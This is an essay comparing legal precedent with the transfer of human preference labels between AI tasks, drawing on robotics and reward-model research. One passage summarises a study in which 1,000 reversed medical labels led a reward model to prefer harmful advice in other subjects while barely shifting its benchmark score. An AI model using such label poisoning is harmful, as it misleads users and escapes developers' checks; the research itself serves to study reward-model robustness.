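# When human judgments on one task should govern an AI's behavior on a similar task

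## What does it mean for a judgment on one task to govern another?

Developers train many AI systems on human judgments. People compare two things a system did and pick the better one, and training then makes the preferred kind of behavior more likely. Each judgment concerns a particular task, but the system later faces tasks that nobody judged. Should the earlier judgments count there, and how much? Common-law courts, such as those of England and the United States, have long worked on a similar problem. A judge with a new dispute has to decide what an earlier decision about different people and facts requires of her.

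A simple case is whether people's judgments of how well a robot arm presses a button can help teach it to close a window. In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 100 comparisons for each of several simulated tasks, including these two. For each comparison, graduate students and staff with some experience of robot arms watched two attempts at the same task and marked the better one. The team then trained the arm on one task using only comparisons from other tasks.

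Earlier, in *PEARL* (2023), Liu, Du and colleagues used judgments about pressing a button to train a robot arm to open a window. They started from four recorded attempts at the button, two by a competent controller and two by one that moved at random. They matched these with attempts at the window to infer which of two window attempts was better, and 87.0 percent of the inferred judgments were right. An arm trained on these judgments opened the window in 88.0 percent of trials with a training method built to tolerate wrong judgments, and in 85.6 percent with the ordinary method. An arm trained on judgments made for the window itself succeeded in 89.2 percent. When the team matched attempts by plain similarity instead, success fell to 44.0 percent.

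Liu and colleagues describe no human judges. Their standard of correctness was a script that read the simulator's measure of success, a common substitute for human judges in this research. So the result shows that a standard of progress toward a goal can transfer from the button task to the window task, but leaves open whether a person's reasons for preferring one button press to another would also transfer.

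A trajectory is a recorded sequence of situations and actions, such as one attempt by the arm. A preference label is a record that a person judged one of two behaviors better than the other. Transfer means using people's judgments on one task, the source task, to train or direct behavior on another, the target task. Here, the button is the source task and the window is the target task.

### From a comparison to a score

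A label covers two trajectories and no others. To get guidance on the rest, developers train a reward model, a program that gives a number to each action in each situation. Adding up the numbers along a trajectory gives its total score, R. A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns two such totals into the probability that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B:

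$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

Suppose each attempt at the button has three steps. The reward model scores the steps of attempt A at 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, and those of attempt B at 0.5, 0.5 and 0, perhaps because only A ends with the finger on the button. The totals are 2 and 1, and the formula gives A a probability of about 0.73. The penalty for this prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the person's actual choice (the label), which is about 0.31 if she chose A and 1.31 if she chose B. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty over all the labels. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) then shifts the arm toward actions that score higher.

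The formula uses only the difference between the totals, so totals of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73. A label therefore doesn't show whether both attempts were good or both were bad, and a single label doesn't show which step made the difference. In the example, the model assigned the extra point to the last step. It could have fitted the same label equally well by assigning the point to a smoother approach, but it would then have scored attempts at a window quite differently.

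Chatbots are trained in much the same way. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the usual steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators rank a language model's possible answers, and developers combine the rankings where several people judged the same answer. Developers then use the rankings to build a reward model, whose scores guide further training. The reward model can score any answer, including answers to questions unlike any the annotators saw, so developers rely on old judgments in new situations even if they have never heard of preference transfer.

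### Why anyone reuses labels

The plainest reason to reuse judgments from one task on another is to avoid collecting new ones. In the usual procedure each new task needs its own set of comparisons, and Liu and colleagues point out that the labels from the last task then go to waste. Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, addressed the same problem with labels that name a style, such as "grasp low", without ranking it above "grasp high", since either can be right when a user asks for it. They transferred these labels from picking and placing objects to pushing a bowl, and from air hockey to billiards, by training a model on the old task's labels to recognize the styles in unlabeled demonstrations of the new task. With this model's help, a real robot followed the requested style in 92.5 percent of trials, compared with 52.5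 percent for one that adapted to the new demonstrations without any style labels. The old labels could only identify styles that the new demonstrations already contained.

Sometimes nobody can judge a task in time, however much money is available. In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) imagines a user who tells an AI assistant to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, for a date that turns out to be the day of the Indianapolis 500. The top room costs $1,000, and an equally good one in the next city is far cheaper. The request doesn't make clear whether the user wants to be near the race or as far from it as possible. The assistant can ask, but Boeglin notes that asking in real time is not always possible and that an assistant that always asks is not much use. When it doesn't ask, it has to rely on what this user, or other people, preferred in other situations.

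### The vocabulary of precedent

A precedent is a court decision on a point of law that later courts must take into account. Most cases set no precedent because the parties dispute only what happened, not what the law is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* has an example that puts most of the vocabulary to work. A trustee, who holds property for someone else's benefit, wrongly gives it to a third person. She pays nothing for it and knows nothing of the wrong. The beneficiary sues, and the court orders her to give the property back, because she received trust property, in breach of trust, without paying. That ruling, on the facts the court treated as decisive, is the ratio decidendi of the case, and it binds later courts. The judge may also have remarked on what would have followed had she paid half the price. The result did not depend on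 the remark, so it belongs to the obiter dicta, which do not bind. (Judges seldom label the ratio as such, and later courts have to work it out.)

A second recipient also paid nothing, but he has since used the property as security for a loan. All the decisive facts of the first case are present, but the court may still distinguish the precedent, which means declining to follow it because the new case differs in a way that justifies another result. It could hold that a recipient who has relied on the gift to his disadvantage may keep it. Any narrower ruling must still produce the old result on the old facts, so the court cannot base it on the second recipient's good faith, because the first recipient also acted in good faith and lost.

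A court that thinks the first decision was a mistake needs a different power, overruling, which deprives the decision of its force as precedent. Only some courts can overrule a given decision. England's Court of Appeal could not overrule the House of Lords, long the country's highest court, but it could distinguish the Lords' decisions.

A court extends a decision by analogy when a new case falls outside the decision's ratio. It asks whether the reasons for the decision also apply to the new facts. If the law lets people consent to a tattoo, it has good reason to let them consent to a decorative branding. The analogy between boxing and sadomasochism is much weaker, although both involve deliberately doing some harm to a willing person.

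Precedent and analogy differ in force, and the difference matters a good deal for AI. A court must follow a precedent that it cannot distinguish, even if the judge thinks the earlier decision was wrong, unless the court has the power to overrule it and does so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an analogy does not bind a court. It supports one side, more strongly the closer it is, and the court weighs it with every other reason. A court can also reject an analogy in one case without preventing anyone from raising it in the next.

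The robotics researchers do not use these terms, but the terms fit their problem. The old labels apply directly to a new attempt at the same button. They seem to apply to a window only by analogy, unless the labelers had a wider reason for their judgments, such as that the arm should go straight to its object and not knock anything over. In that case, the labels already covered the window. No single label binds a reward model, which fits the whole set of labels as best it can, but someone still has to choose how much weight each label gets. The ordinary training formula gives a label carried over from another task the same weight as one a person made for the current task. Wang and colleagues instead scale each carried label by their confidence in the match, which is closer to how a court handles an analogy.

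### Who has compared law with alignment

The comparison is part of a wider discussion of law and AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human aims and values. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) traces the connection between law and AI to Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics of 1942 and to a 1950 paper in which Alan Turing compared a learning machine to the United States Constitution, which can adapt. Detailed comparisons are much more recent. Boeglin lists three forerunners: a 2019 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, which compared alignment to the problem of contracts that cannot foresee everything; John Nay's 2023 work on using law to inform AI; and a 2025 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and others for AI agents that obey human laws.

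Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, drafted in 2024 and published in 2025, puts precedent at the center of its argument. He could find no earlier work that argued from jurisprudence proper, the theory of how judges should decide cases. He claims that alignment and jurisprudence share one structure. A judge extends the pattern of past decisions to a new dispute, and a model extends the pattern of its training data to a new prompt, so training data plays the role of precedent. In both fields, the choice has to rest on values when the past supports more than one answer. He also lists the cost of collecting human feedback for every novel circumstance among the main obstacles to present training methods.

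Kolt and colleagues survey the field of legal alignment and divide it into three routes: designing AI systems to comply with the content of law, applying legal methods of reasoning to situations that the rules do not settle, and using legal institutions as a model for trust and oversight. Reasoning from past cases belongs to the second route. They present legal alignment as a lower bound on acceptable behavior, to be used alongside other methods.

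Boeglin argues that earlier writers focused too much on using law to identify misconduct by AI. He would use law to guide AI's behavior, since it already contains worked-out answers to the questions an AI assistant faces: how far its authority goes, whom it serves, what that person wants, and which ethical limits apply.

These three sources do not support the comparison independently, because Caputo is a lead author of the joint survey and Boeglin is a core contributor to it. Caputo's analogy between precedent and training data is also rather loose, since most of the text that a language model trains on does not settle a dispute. A preference label is closer to a precedent, because it decides between two sides on particular facts and somebody then uses the decision elsewhere.

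### Where the comparison gives out

Even a preference label lacks most of what makes a precedent usable. A common-law judgment typically has five parts: the facts, the legal question, the reasoning, the ruling and the result. A label in the study by Wang and colleagues consists of two recorded trajectories and a preference for A, B or neither, which correspond to the facts and the result. Instructions to the labelers may supply something like the question, such as which answer is more helpful, but the reasoning and the ruling are missing. One labeler may prefer a button press because it was quick and another because it was gentle, and their labels will be identical. Those two reasons could favor opposite attempts on a task involving a window with fragile glass.

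Judges rarely spell out their own ratio either, so lawyers too have to reconstruct what a case stands for. A large set of labels can also provide some of the information an opinion would. If people keep choosing the gentle attempt when it is slower, speed was not their reason. But lawyers can work from the court's account of its reasons, and Caputo calls the seemingly surplus detail in judicial opinions a reservoir of context that later readers can draw on. A developer who has just the labels can rule out a reason only if the pairs people saw happened to test it.

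A labeler's judgment also differs from a court's decision, which binds later courts, right or wrong, because the legal system gives it that status. Coyne distinguishes three roles an annotator might have: extending the designers' own views to cases they have no time for, giving evidence about some fact or about what a community thinks, or deciding with authority as a representative of the public. He finds it implausible that a lone annotator has authority just by being an annotator. Annotators do have power, since their choices shape what the system does, and Caputo quotes Hannah Rose Kirk and others, who call this "the tyranny of the crowdworker". But that power doesn't oblige anyone to follow their judgments. The graduate students who compared button presses could help a developer guess what people want from a robot at a window, but she can drop their labels if she has better evidence about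 windows, whereas a lower court can't disregard a binding decision just because it thinks the decision is mistaken.

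## What does an earlier judgment settle?

A lower court that has to follow an earlier decision must first work out what was decided. It can easily see which side won. Identifying the ratio, the ruling that binds later courts, takes more interpretation, and lawyers can agree on the wording of a judgment but still disagree about how much it covers.

The stock example involves a snail. In August 1928 a friend bought Mrs. Donoghue ice cream and ginger beer at a café in Paisley, Scotland. The ginger beer came in a bottle of dark, opaque glass. Mrs. Donoghue had drunk some of it when, she claimed, her friend poured out the rest and a decomposed snail floated out. She fell ill and sued the manufacturer, David Stevenson, for £500. Her difficulty was that she had no contract with him. The Scottish appeal judges thought that a manufacturer owed no duty of care to someone in her position unless the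 article was dangerous in itself or he knew it to be dangerous. In the House of Lords' *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), three judges out of five held that she had a good claim if her story was true. (Nobody ever found out whether it was. One of the parties died before the trial, as Lücke notes in *Ratio Decidendi* (1989).)

None of the judges thought the snail itself mattered. The Scottish judges had already rejected the same claim about a mouse, and Lord Buckmaster, who dissented, found no difference between the cases except that "a mouse is not a snail". The three judges in the majority differed once they described the case more generally. Lord Macmillan wrote of people who make food and drink for the public to consume in the form in which they issue it. Lord Thankerton stressed that Stevenson, by sealing his drink so that nobody could examine it on the way, had put himself in a direct relationship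 with whoever drank it.

Lord Atkin gave at least three versions of the rule in one opinion. One covers only articles of common household use, including soap and cleaning powder. Another covers "products" generally, if the maker means them to reach the consumer with no reasonable possibility of examination in between. The widest version, now famous, is that you must take reasonable care not to injure your neighbor, meaning anyone so closely and directly affected by what you do that you ought to have them in mind.

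All of these fit the result and give different answers only in later cases. If carelessly made soap burns somebody's skin, each of Atkin's versions covers the injury, but Macmillan's words about food and drink don't. A car with a defective wheel is a harder case. Atkin admired an American decision that held a carmaker liable, but he left open whether he would have decided it the same way, because the first buyer of a car may have a chance to examine it. The neighbor principle could also cover people who aren't manufacturers, such as careless drivers.

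The two dissenters cited this breadth as a reason to reject the duty. Lord Buckmaster argued that if the maker of ginger beer owed a duty to strangers, so must the maker of every article, and he saw no reason to exempt the builder of a house, whom English law did not hold liable. Lord Tomlin thought it logically impossible to stop short of a duty on every maker.

### How lawyers look for the ratio

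The simplest method is to treat the rule that the judge stated as the ratio. *Ratio Decidendi and Rules of Law* examines four reasons for rejecting this method: the judge may have stated no rule, or one that is too wide, or one that is too narrow, and several judges hearing the same appeal may have stated unrelated rules. Atkin himself warned against stating the law more widely than a case requires. He said that in reported cases of this kind "the actual decision alone should carry authority", which makes it harder to rely on his neighbor principle.

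According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lawyers read a judgment as a whole and in light of the surrounding law, and the court's reasoning usually supports one level of generality over another. When it doesn't, nobody can state the ruling very precisely.

Where judges write separately, as they traditionally do in Britain, lawyers also have to count how many judges share each reason. In an example from *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (Schauer, 2009), one judge decides for the plaintiff for reasons x, y and z, a second decides for her for reasons p, q and x, and a third decides against her. The ratio is x, the only reason that a majority shares. In the snail case, this method yields something like a duty on people who make food or drink and seal it so that nobody can inspect it before the consumer does, which is much narrower than the neighbor principle. Even this count is open to argument,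 because Thankerton said he entirely agreed with Atkin's discussion of the earlier cases, and Macmillan was prepared to accept a very broad 1883 statement about negligence as a sound guide.

### Goodhart's material facts

In 1930 the legal theorist Arthur Goodhart proposed a test for finding a case's ratio that did not depend on the judge's own statement of the rule. Under his test, the ratio consists of the facts the judge treated as material and the decision he based on them. Lücke repeats one of Goodhart's examples, from 1925, in which a woman died of shock after a truck carelessly left unattended ran down a hill and endangered her child. Her husband recovered damages. Goodhart said that whether a bystander's family could also recover depends on whether the judge treated the woman's being the child's mother as material. If he treated it as immaterial, the bystander's family would recover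 too.

Julius Stone, an Australian legal theorist, objected that the same fact has many true descriptions. The woman who had to give back the trust property had not paid for it, which was surely material. But the material fact could be that she gave nothing, in which case a token sum would have let her keep the property, or that she gave less than a reasonable price, or less than the trustee could have got on the open market. Each description is true, and each produces a different rule. Ginger beer is likewise a drink, a consumable, an article for human use and a thing that can injure people if made carelessly. Stone concluded that precedents leave judges "leeways of choice".

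The legal historian A. W. B. Simpson objected that Goodhart's formula departs from legal practice, since lawyers usually identify the ratio with the court's ruling on the disputed point of law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the formula does not eliminate distinguishing, because the case of the second recipient, who borrowed against the property, has the same material facts as the first plus a new one.

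Lücke nonetheless regards Goodhart's theory as the best anyone has proposed, provided "facts" is understood to mean the actual facts of the case, from which later courts reason by analogy. I think this clarification repairs the theory, but it means we can no longer hope to derive a rule from the facts.

Schauer asks who decides which facts are material. If a statute or some other rule makes "car" material and "Buick" immaterial, then that rule, rather than the precedent, settles the later case. His answer is to look at what the court said. When a police commissioner sued the *New York Times* for libel, the US Supreme Court's 1964 decision described him as a "public official", so the decision applied to all public officials. Schauer notes that a reason is always broader than the result it supports, so a strict lawyer would have to class it as obiter dicta, or non-binding remarks, even though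 nobody could apply the decision to a new case without it.

Occasionally a court gives no reasons. In *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864), a buyer agreed to take cotton arriving on a ship called *Peerless*, but the seller meant a different ship of the same name. The court ruled for the defendants in one sentence, and Lücke remarks that generations of lawyers have debated the judgment's effect. When a decision had no opinion, Goodhart would have treated every fact in the record as material unless it was plainly immaterial, which would make the ratio very narrow.

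### What binds: a rule, a principle or a weighing of reasons

Lawyers who agree on the ratio can still disagree about what kind of thing it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three accounts. (Grant Lamond, who wrote the entry, holds the last of them, and it comes off best in his telling.)

Joseph Raz, Neil MacCormick, Larry Alexander and Schauer have all defended versions of the view that a precedent lays down a rule, much as a statute does. The main objection is that courts distinguish new cases from earlier ones. The second recipient of trust property clearly falls under the rule from the first case, but even a lower court may make an exception for him, and thereby narrow a rule it has no power to overrule. Raz suggested that a court may change the rule only as the earlier court would have, and Schauer suggested a presumption against changing it at all. Lamond replies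 that judges observe neither limit. Alexander and Emily Sherwin accept the objection and would have courts stop distinguishing. Stevens reports in *Reasoning by Precedent* (2018) that they consider this a minor drawback, because they believe the rival accounts can't show how precedent constrains anyone.

Stephen Perry and Michael Moore argue that a decision binds later courts through the principles that justify it. In Moore's version, which is similar to Ronald Dworkin's work, these are the principles that best fit and justify past decisions taken together. This account seems to explain why courts distinguish a precedent when its justification no longer applies, but not why they also do so when the justification still applies and a new consideration outweighs it. It also doesn't explain why analogies don't bind later courts, as they would if a decision's justification bound courts wherever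 it applied.

On Lamond's account, the first court weighed the reasons on both sides of one particular dispute, and later courts must treat that weighing as correct. The ratio lists the facts that prevailed. A later court may ask whether a new fact changes the result, but it can't reopen the old weighing, which is why good faith could not help the second recipient. John Horty and Trevor Bench-Capon have built formal models on this idea. But a judge who dislikes the precedent could seize on any difference at all. Stevens imagines a cruel parent who rewards one child for cleaning her room, punishes the other for the same thing, and claims to be consistent because one of them has a missing tooth. Lamond answers that the new fact must make a better case against the old result than the old facts did alone. That requires judges to compare the strength of reasons across cases, and Alexander doubts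 that they generally can.

### Labels without reasons

A bare preference label, like the one-sentence judgment about the cotton, records only who won. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to store toys. In every comparison, the person sees a large red box and a small blue one, and prefers the attempt that picks up the large red box. Her labels fit both "prefer large" and "prefer red", so a reward model that has learned to reward red will make no mistakes in training. But when the choice is between a large blue box and a small red one, it will wrongly give the higher score to the attempt that picks up the small red box.

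More labels of the same kind won't help, because each fits both rules. Goodhart's advice for unexplained decisions would be to treat both size and color as material and apply the labels only to large red boxes. That is safe but not much use to someone who wants to transfer the labels.

Hwang and colleagues instead attach a short reason to each label, such as "because it picks up the large box". In their method, ReCouPLe, a neural network turns a trajectory τ into a list of numbers, φ. A language model turns the task description into a second list, θ, and the stated reason into a third, ψ. The trajectory's score is φ·θ, which means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the products. Training changes only the network that produces φ.

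The method then splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a part at right angles to it:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

The score splits in the same way, into r∥ = φ∥·θ, which the reason explains, and r⊥ = φ⊥·θ, which is everything else.

In an invented example with two-number lists, let the reason "larger" be ψ = (1, 0) and the task be θ = (0.8, 0.6). Attempt A, with the large red box, has φ = (2, 1), and attempt B, with the small blue box, has φ = (1, 0). The reason accounts for 1.6 points of A's score and 0.8 of B's. The remainder, which might reflect color, is 0.6 for A and 0 for B. An ordinary reward model compares the totals, 2.2 and 0.8, so either part can produce the preference.

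ReCouPLe trains on three penalties:

- The reason loss is the usual penalty for predicting the label badly, but calculated from r∥ alone. In the example the gap is 0.8, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is 0.69, and the penalty is 0.37. Training widens the gap.
- The consistency loss limits how much the remainder can explain. The strict version squares the difference between the two remainders, here 0.6² = 0.36, and training pushes it toward zero. A looser version only encourages the reason's gap to exceed the remainder's gap, and adds the ordinary penalty on the total scores.
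- The ratio penalty applies when r∥ makes up more than a set fraction of the score. It keeps the reason from absorbing the whole score, since a task usually involves more than the one thing the person mentioned.

### What the reasons added

The first experiment turned the box example into simulated tasks in which an arm had to pick, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in picking and pulling, and always blue in placing and pushing. Each task had 1,000 comparisons, and the reason for the preference was always that the cube was larger. Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colors and measured how often the reward model gave the preferred attempt the higher score. Before the swap, every method trained on picking and placing was right at least 94 percent of the time. The results after the swap are as follows, with 0.5 being the score for guessing.

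| Training method | Picking, colors swapped | Placing, colors swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only, one task | 0.540 | 0.830 |
| Labels only, both tasks | 0.600 | 0.820 |
| Both tasks, reason as an extra score | 0.620 | 0.800 |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 0.820 | 0.940 |
| ReCouPLe, looser version | 0.633 | 0.807 |

The labels from both tasks together rule out "prefer red", since the larger cube was blue in placing. They don't rule out "prefer red when picking and blue when placing", which is roughly like a court confining each precedent to its own facts. The third method in the table was also trained on the stated reason, but its main score could still depend on color, and it gained almost nothing. Removing the consistency loss from ReCouPLe lowered average accuracy after the swap from 0.872 to 0.726. Most of the benefit therefore came from treating the stated reason as the basis for the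 choice and discounting the rest.

Reasons could also make up for a shortage of labels. On picking, the strict version reached an accuracy of 0.733 with 200 comparisons per task, while training on labels alone reached 0.693 with 2,000. On placing, the two were about equal, at 0.747 and 0.767. When only a quarter of the 1,000 comparisons had reasons, accuracy on picking was still 0.783.

Other results were mixed. With all four tasks in training, labels alone scored a perfect 1.000 on pushing after the swap, and on pulling they beat the strict version 0.907 to 0.860. The strict version's advantage was clearer when the reward model worked from camera images. After two-task training on images, labels alone scored 0.167 on picking, far worse than guessing, which suggests the model was mostly following color. The strict version scored 0.707 after the same training and 0.960 after training on four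 tasks.

The second experiment tested transfer to a task without any labels, using Meta-World, a standard collection of simulated robot tasks. The team trained on pushing a puck, pushing it past a wall, and picking it up and placing it beyond a wall, with 2,000 comparisons and reasons for each task. The new task was to pick up the puck and place it with no wall in the way. Accuracy on this task was 0.547 with labels alone, 0.553 with the extra-score method, 0.663 with strict ReCouPLe and 0.627 with the looser version. That is a real improvement on near-guesswork, but the strict version still got about one pair in three wrong, and the test had only 100 pairs. Hwang and colleagues also used the reward models' scores to train the robot arm. They report up to twice the success rate of the other methods on new tasks, but show the rates only in a chart, without listing the figures.

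The new task closely resembled the old ones, and two of the reasons that applied to it, that the arm "lifts puck cleanly" and "finishes at goal spot", had already appeared word for word in training. The part of the new score that lies along an old reason is (φ·ψ)(ψ·θ)/‖ψ‖², where θ now describes the new task. The reason's weight on the new task therefore depends on ψ·θ, which measures how closely the language model associates the reason with the task description. Nobody judges whether the reason ought to count there, and a description that mentions lifting only to forbid it might still score as close to a reason about lifting.

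A stated reason, like a ratio, has a level of generality. Suppose the person preferred the large box "because it is larger", and the arm must now choose a box for a narrow shelf. The legal theorists were not writing about robots, but their accounts give different answers here. If the label laid down a rule, the arm should take the larger box. If the underlying purpose governs, it should take a box that holds the toys and fits the shelf. On Lamond's view, the label shows only that size outweighed whatever favored the small box in the original comparison. That comparison involved no shelf, so the shelf could justify a different choice.

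### Whether the stated reason is the real one

No person supplied the labels or the reasons in these experiments. For the cubes, a program attached the same true sentence to every label. For the puck, the simulator's reward was a sum of parts, such as grip and lift, and the program picked one part at random as the reason, favoring parts that had contributed more to the preference. If three parts contributed 2, 1 and 0 points, it would cite them about 67, 24 and 9 percent of the time. Hwang and colleagues meant this to imitate people who sometimes mention a secondary factor. But every reason came from the same reward that had produced the choice, while people may cite something that had no effect on their choice.

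There is well-known evidence that people can be wrong about why they made a judgment. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which passersby chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Most didn't notice and went on to explain why they had chosen it, sometimes pointing to features that only the rejected face had.

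A mistaken reason could do particular damage in ReCouPLe. If a labeler preferred a box because it was red but said she preferred it for its size, the strict consistency loss would train the reward model to disregard color. That might be welcome if size is what she would care about on reflection, but it would be a bad result if she wanted a red box and hadn't realized it.

Lawyers have a similar dispute about judges. Schauer describes a long line of skeptics, including political scientists who argue that ideology and policy preferences explain the US Supreme Court's decisions better than legal reasoning does. The skeptics generally think judges misunderstand their own motives rather than lie about them. But a later court doesn't need to settle this dispute, because it must follow a precedent whatever the judges' motives were. A developer who uses labels as evidence of what people want can't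 ignore motives so easily, because a false stated reason makes the evidence misleading.

Unlike a court, a developer can usually go back and ask the person who made the earlier judgment. If a labeler says that she chose the red box for its size, the developer can show her a large blue box and a small red one. If the labeler picks the small red one, size was not her only reason. Hwang and colleagues propose, as future work, that systems request reasons only for the comparisons where a reason would be most informative, and a developer could choose which reasons to check in the same way.

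## How are preference labels carried to a new task?

Most developers pool preference labels from many tasks, train one reward model on all of them, and use it to score outputs on new tasks. They never decide that a particular judgment applies to a particular new task. A few robotics researchers instead pair attempts at the old task with attempts at the new one and copy the old attempts' labels to their matches. Pooling is much harder to inspect because nobody compares the old and new tasks.

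### Pooling the labels

Pooling works only if the reward model can handle distribution shift, a change between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. For *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 such shifts. Each pairs a source set of questions with a target set of another kind, such as programming problems with questions about US history. Every question has a good answer and a bad one, and the reward model should score the good one higher. ChatGPT wrote all or part of most of the datasets, usually including a deliberately bad answer, so most of the labels were not fresh human judgments. A student checked samples from seven datasets and agreed with about 94 percent of the labels.

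The team used LLaMA-30B, a language model that Meta released in 2023. After training only on programming problems, it scored the better answer higher on 84 percent of the history questions, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Reward models that do well on ordinary questions may not have learned to check whether an answer follows its instruction. To test this, the team wrote questions where the answer that follows the instruction differs from the one that most resembles ordinary internet text. In a simplified example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks but not to answer in capitals, and the prompt includes an offer of $100 for using capitals anyway. Reward models that did well on ordinary questions often failed on these. They also favored accurate answers when the instructions explicitly asked for inaccurate ones.

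Clymer and colleagues found a partial explanation in perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. They compared the reward model with a rule that uses no labels and picks the answer with the lower perplexity. On the target questions, the reward model agreed with this rule 70 percent of the time and with the correct answer 66 percent of the time. Much of the apparent transfer from programming to history may therefore have come from the language model's original training on text. Larger models did better on the ordinary shifts but, on average, no better on the trick questions. The team also tried several other training methods on the 15 hardest shifts, and the best method did about as well as guessing, or worse, on six of those shifts.

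Reward models newer than LLaMA-30B also lose accuracy on unfamiliar labels. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, used three well-known collections of comparisons that are all supposed to capture helpfulness. A Llama model trained on one of them, HelpSteer3, agreed with 79.3 percent of that collection's held-out labels but only 61.0 percent of the labels in another, Anthropic Helpful. Anthropic's labels are somewhat harder to predict, since a model trained on them directly reached 72.6 percent. Training on HelpSteer3 instead still lowered agreement by almost 12 points.

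This was one of the worse cases. The average loss was 5.22 points over all such moves, which included three collections about harmlessness and a second family of models. The work was mainly about training on labels from a smaller, less accurate model. With ordinary training, replacing correct labels with the smaller model's guesses led to a further loss of 1.15 points on the unfamiliar collections. The change of collection therefore caused a larger loss than the errors in the smaller model's labels.

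The cause of the loss is hard to identify because the collections differ in so many ways. Preferred answers average 389 tokens (pieces of words) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Anthropic's annotators chose between two answers, several people graded each HelpSteer3 comparison, and the third collection, UltraFeedback, takes its preferences from GPT-4. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't separate the effects of these differences. Some of the loss may not be error. If one group of annotators wanted short answers and another wanted thorough ones, no single ranking could satisfy both.

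Zhou and Li (2026) tested this last problem in *RMGAP*. They point out that most tests of reward models assume one universal preference, and they wrote 1,097 test cases covering different preferences in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. They had 24 leading reward models pick the best of several answers, and the most accurate model was right 49.27 percent of the time.

A developer also cannot rely on how large a change seems to her to predict how much it will affect a reward model. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites an experiment in which translating the questions into other languages, a change any person would see at once, lowered a reward model's accuracy only from 72.3 to 70.29 percent. But *reWordBench* (2025) found that top-ranked reward models were all brittle under small changes that left the meaning or the correct ranking intact,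 including paraphrases that a person might not notice.

### How far a pooled label reaches

Preference labels can also affect a model's judgments on tasks where they shouldn't apply. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) took a strong reward model trained on 26 million comparisons and trained it further on only 1,000 pairs of medical answers with the labels reversed, so that harmful advice counted as better than sound advice. Before this further training, the model did not score the harmful answer higher in any of 799 test pairs. Afterward, it did so in an average of 86.0 percent of pairs across seven other subjects, including law, careers and sports. When the reversed labels were about financial advice instead, the figure was 97.3 percent.

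Narrow training of any kind might have caused some of this damage, so Puri and Prakash also trained a copy on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favored the politer one. That copy preferred the harmful answer in only 9.5 percent of the test pairs, so the reversed labels themselves had a large effect. Yet they lowered the reward model's overall score on a standard benchmark by only about 5 points, and a developer who checked only that score could easily miss the change. The effect was more limited on eight open-ended questions, such as what the system would do as ruler of the world, where the model trained on reversed medical labels preferred the harmful answer in 16.9 percent of pairs.

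A thousand labels about medicine fit "prefer harmful medical advice" and "prefer harmful advice" equally well. Similarly, the snail decision fit both a rule about food and drink and Lord Atkin's broader neighbor principle. Lawyers could argue about how broadly to read that decision, but the reward model learned the broader rule in training without anyone choosing it.

Pooling has worked better in robotics, where a written instruction can specify the new task. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained one reward model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. A program constructed the comparisons without human labels. It ranked a successful attempt above a failed one at the same task, and a recording that matched the instruction above a recording of a different task. It also played part of a good recording backward and ranked the result below the original.

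The team tested the model on 976 recordings from three institutions, some showing robots absent from its training data. The model had to rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. The share of pairs it ordered correctly exceeded the share it ordered wrongly by 64 percentage points, compared with 50 for the best earlier model. When a real robot arm practiced one task with the model's scores as its reward, its success rate rose from 20 to 85 percent within 45 minutes.

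The standard these labels carry from task to task is whether the robot is getting closer to completing the instruction. They don't measure whether people would like how it gets there. Even applying that standard depends heavily on how well the model interprets the instruction. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) considers a reward model that is trained on opening a drawer and must then score attempts to close one. The two tasks look almost the same, but progress in one is failure in the other, and the paper calls this kind of generalization challenging with its small dataset.

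### Matching attempts across two tasks

PEARL, the method behind the button and window experiment, explicitly compares the two tasks. It needs a few labeled attempts at the old task and some unlabeled attempts at the new one. Each attempt at the button is represented by a list of numbers that record the arm's situation and action at each of 50 steps. The Euclidean distance between two such lists (straight-line distance, extended to many dimensions) measures how differently the two attempts went. Liu and colleagues first calculate this distance for every pair of button attempts and, separately, for every pair of window attempts.

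They never measure the distance from a button attempt to a window attempt. Such a distance would mean little, because a movement that is right for a button on a wall may be wrong for a window. It also can't be calculated when the recordings for the two tasks contain different numbers of measurements.

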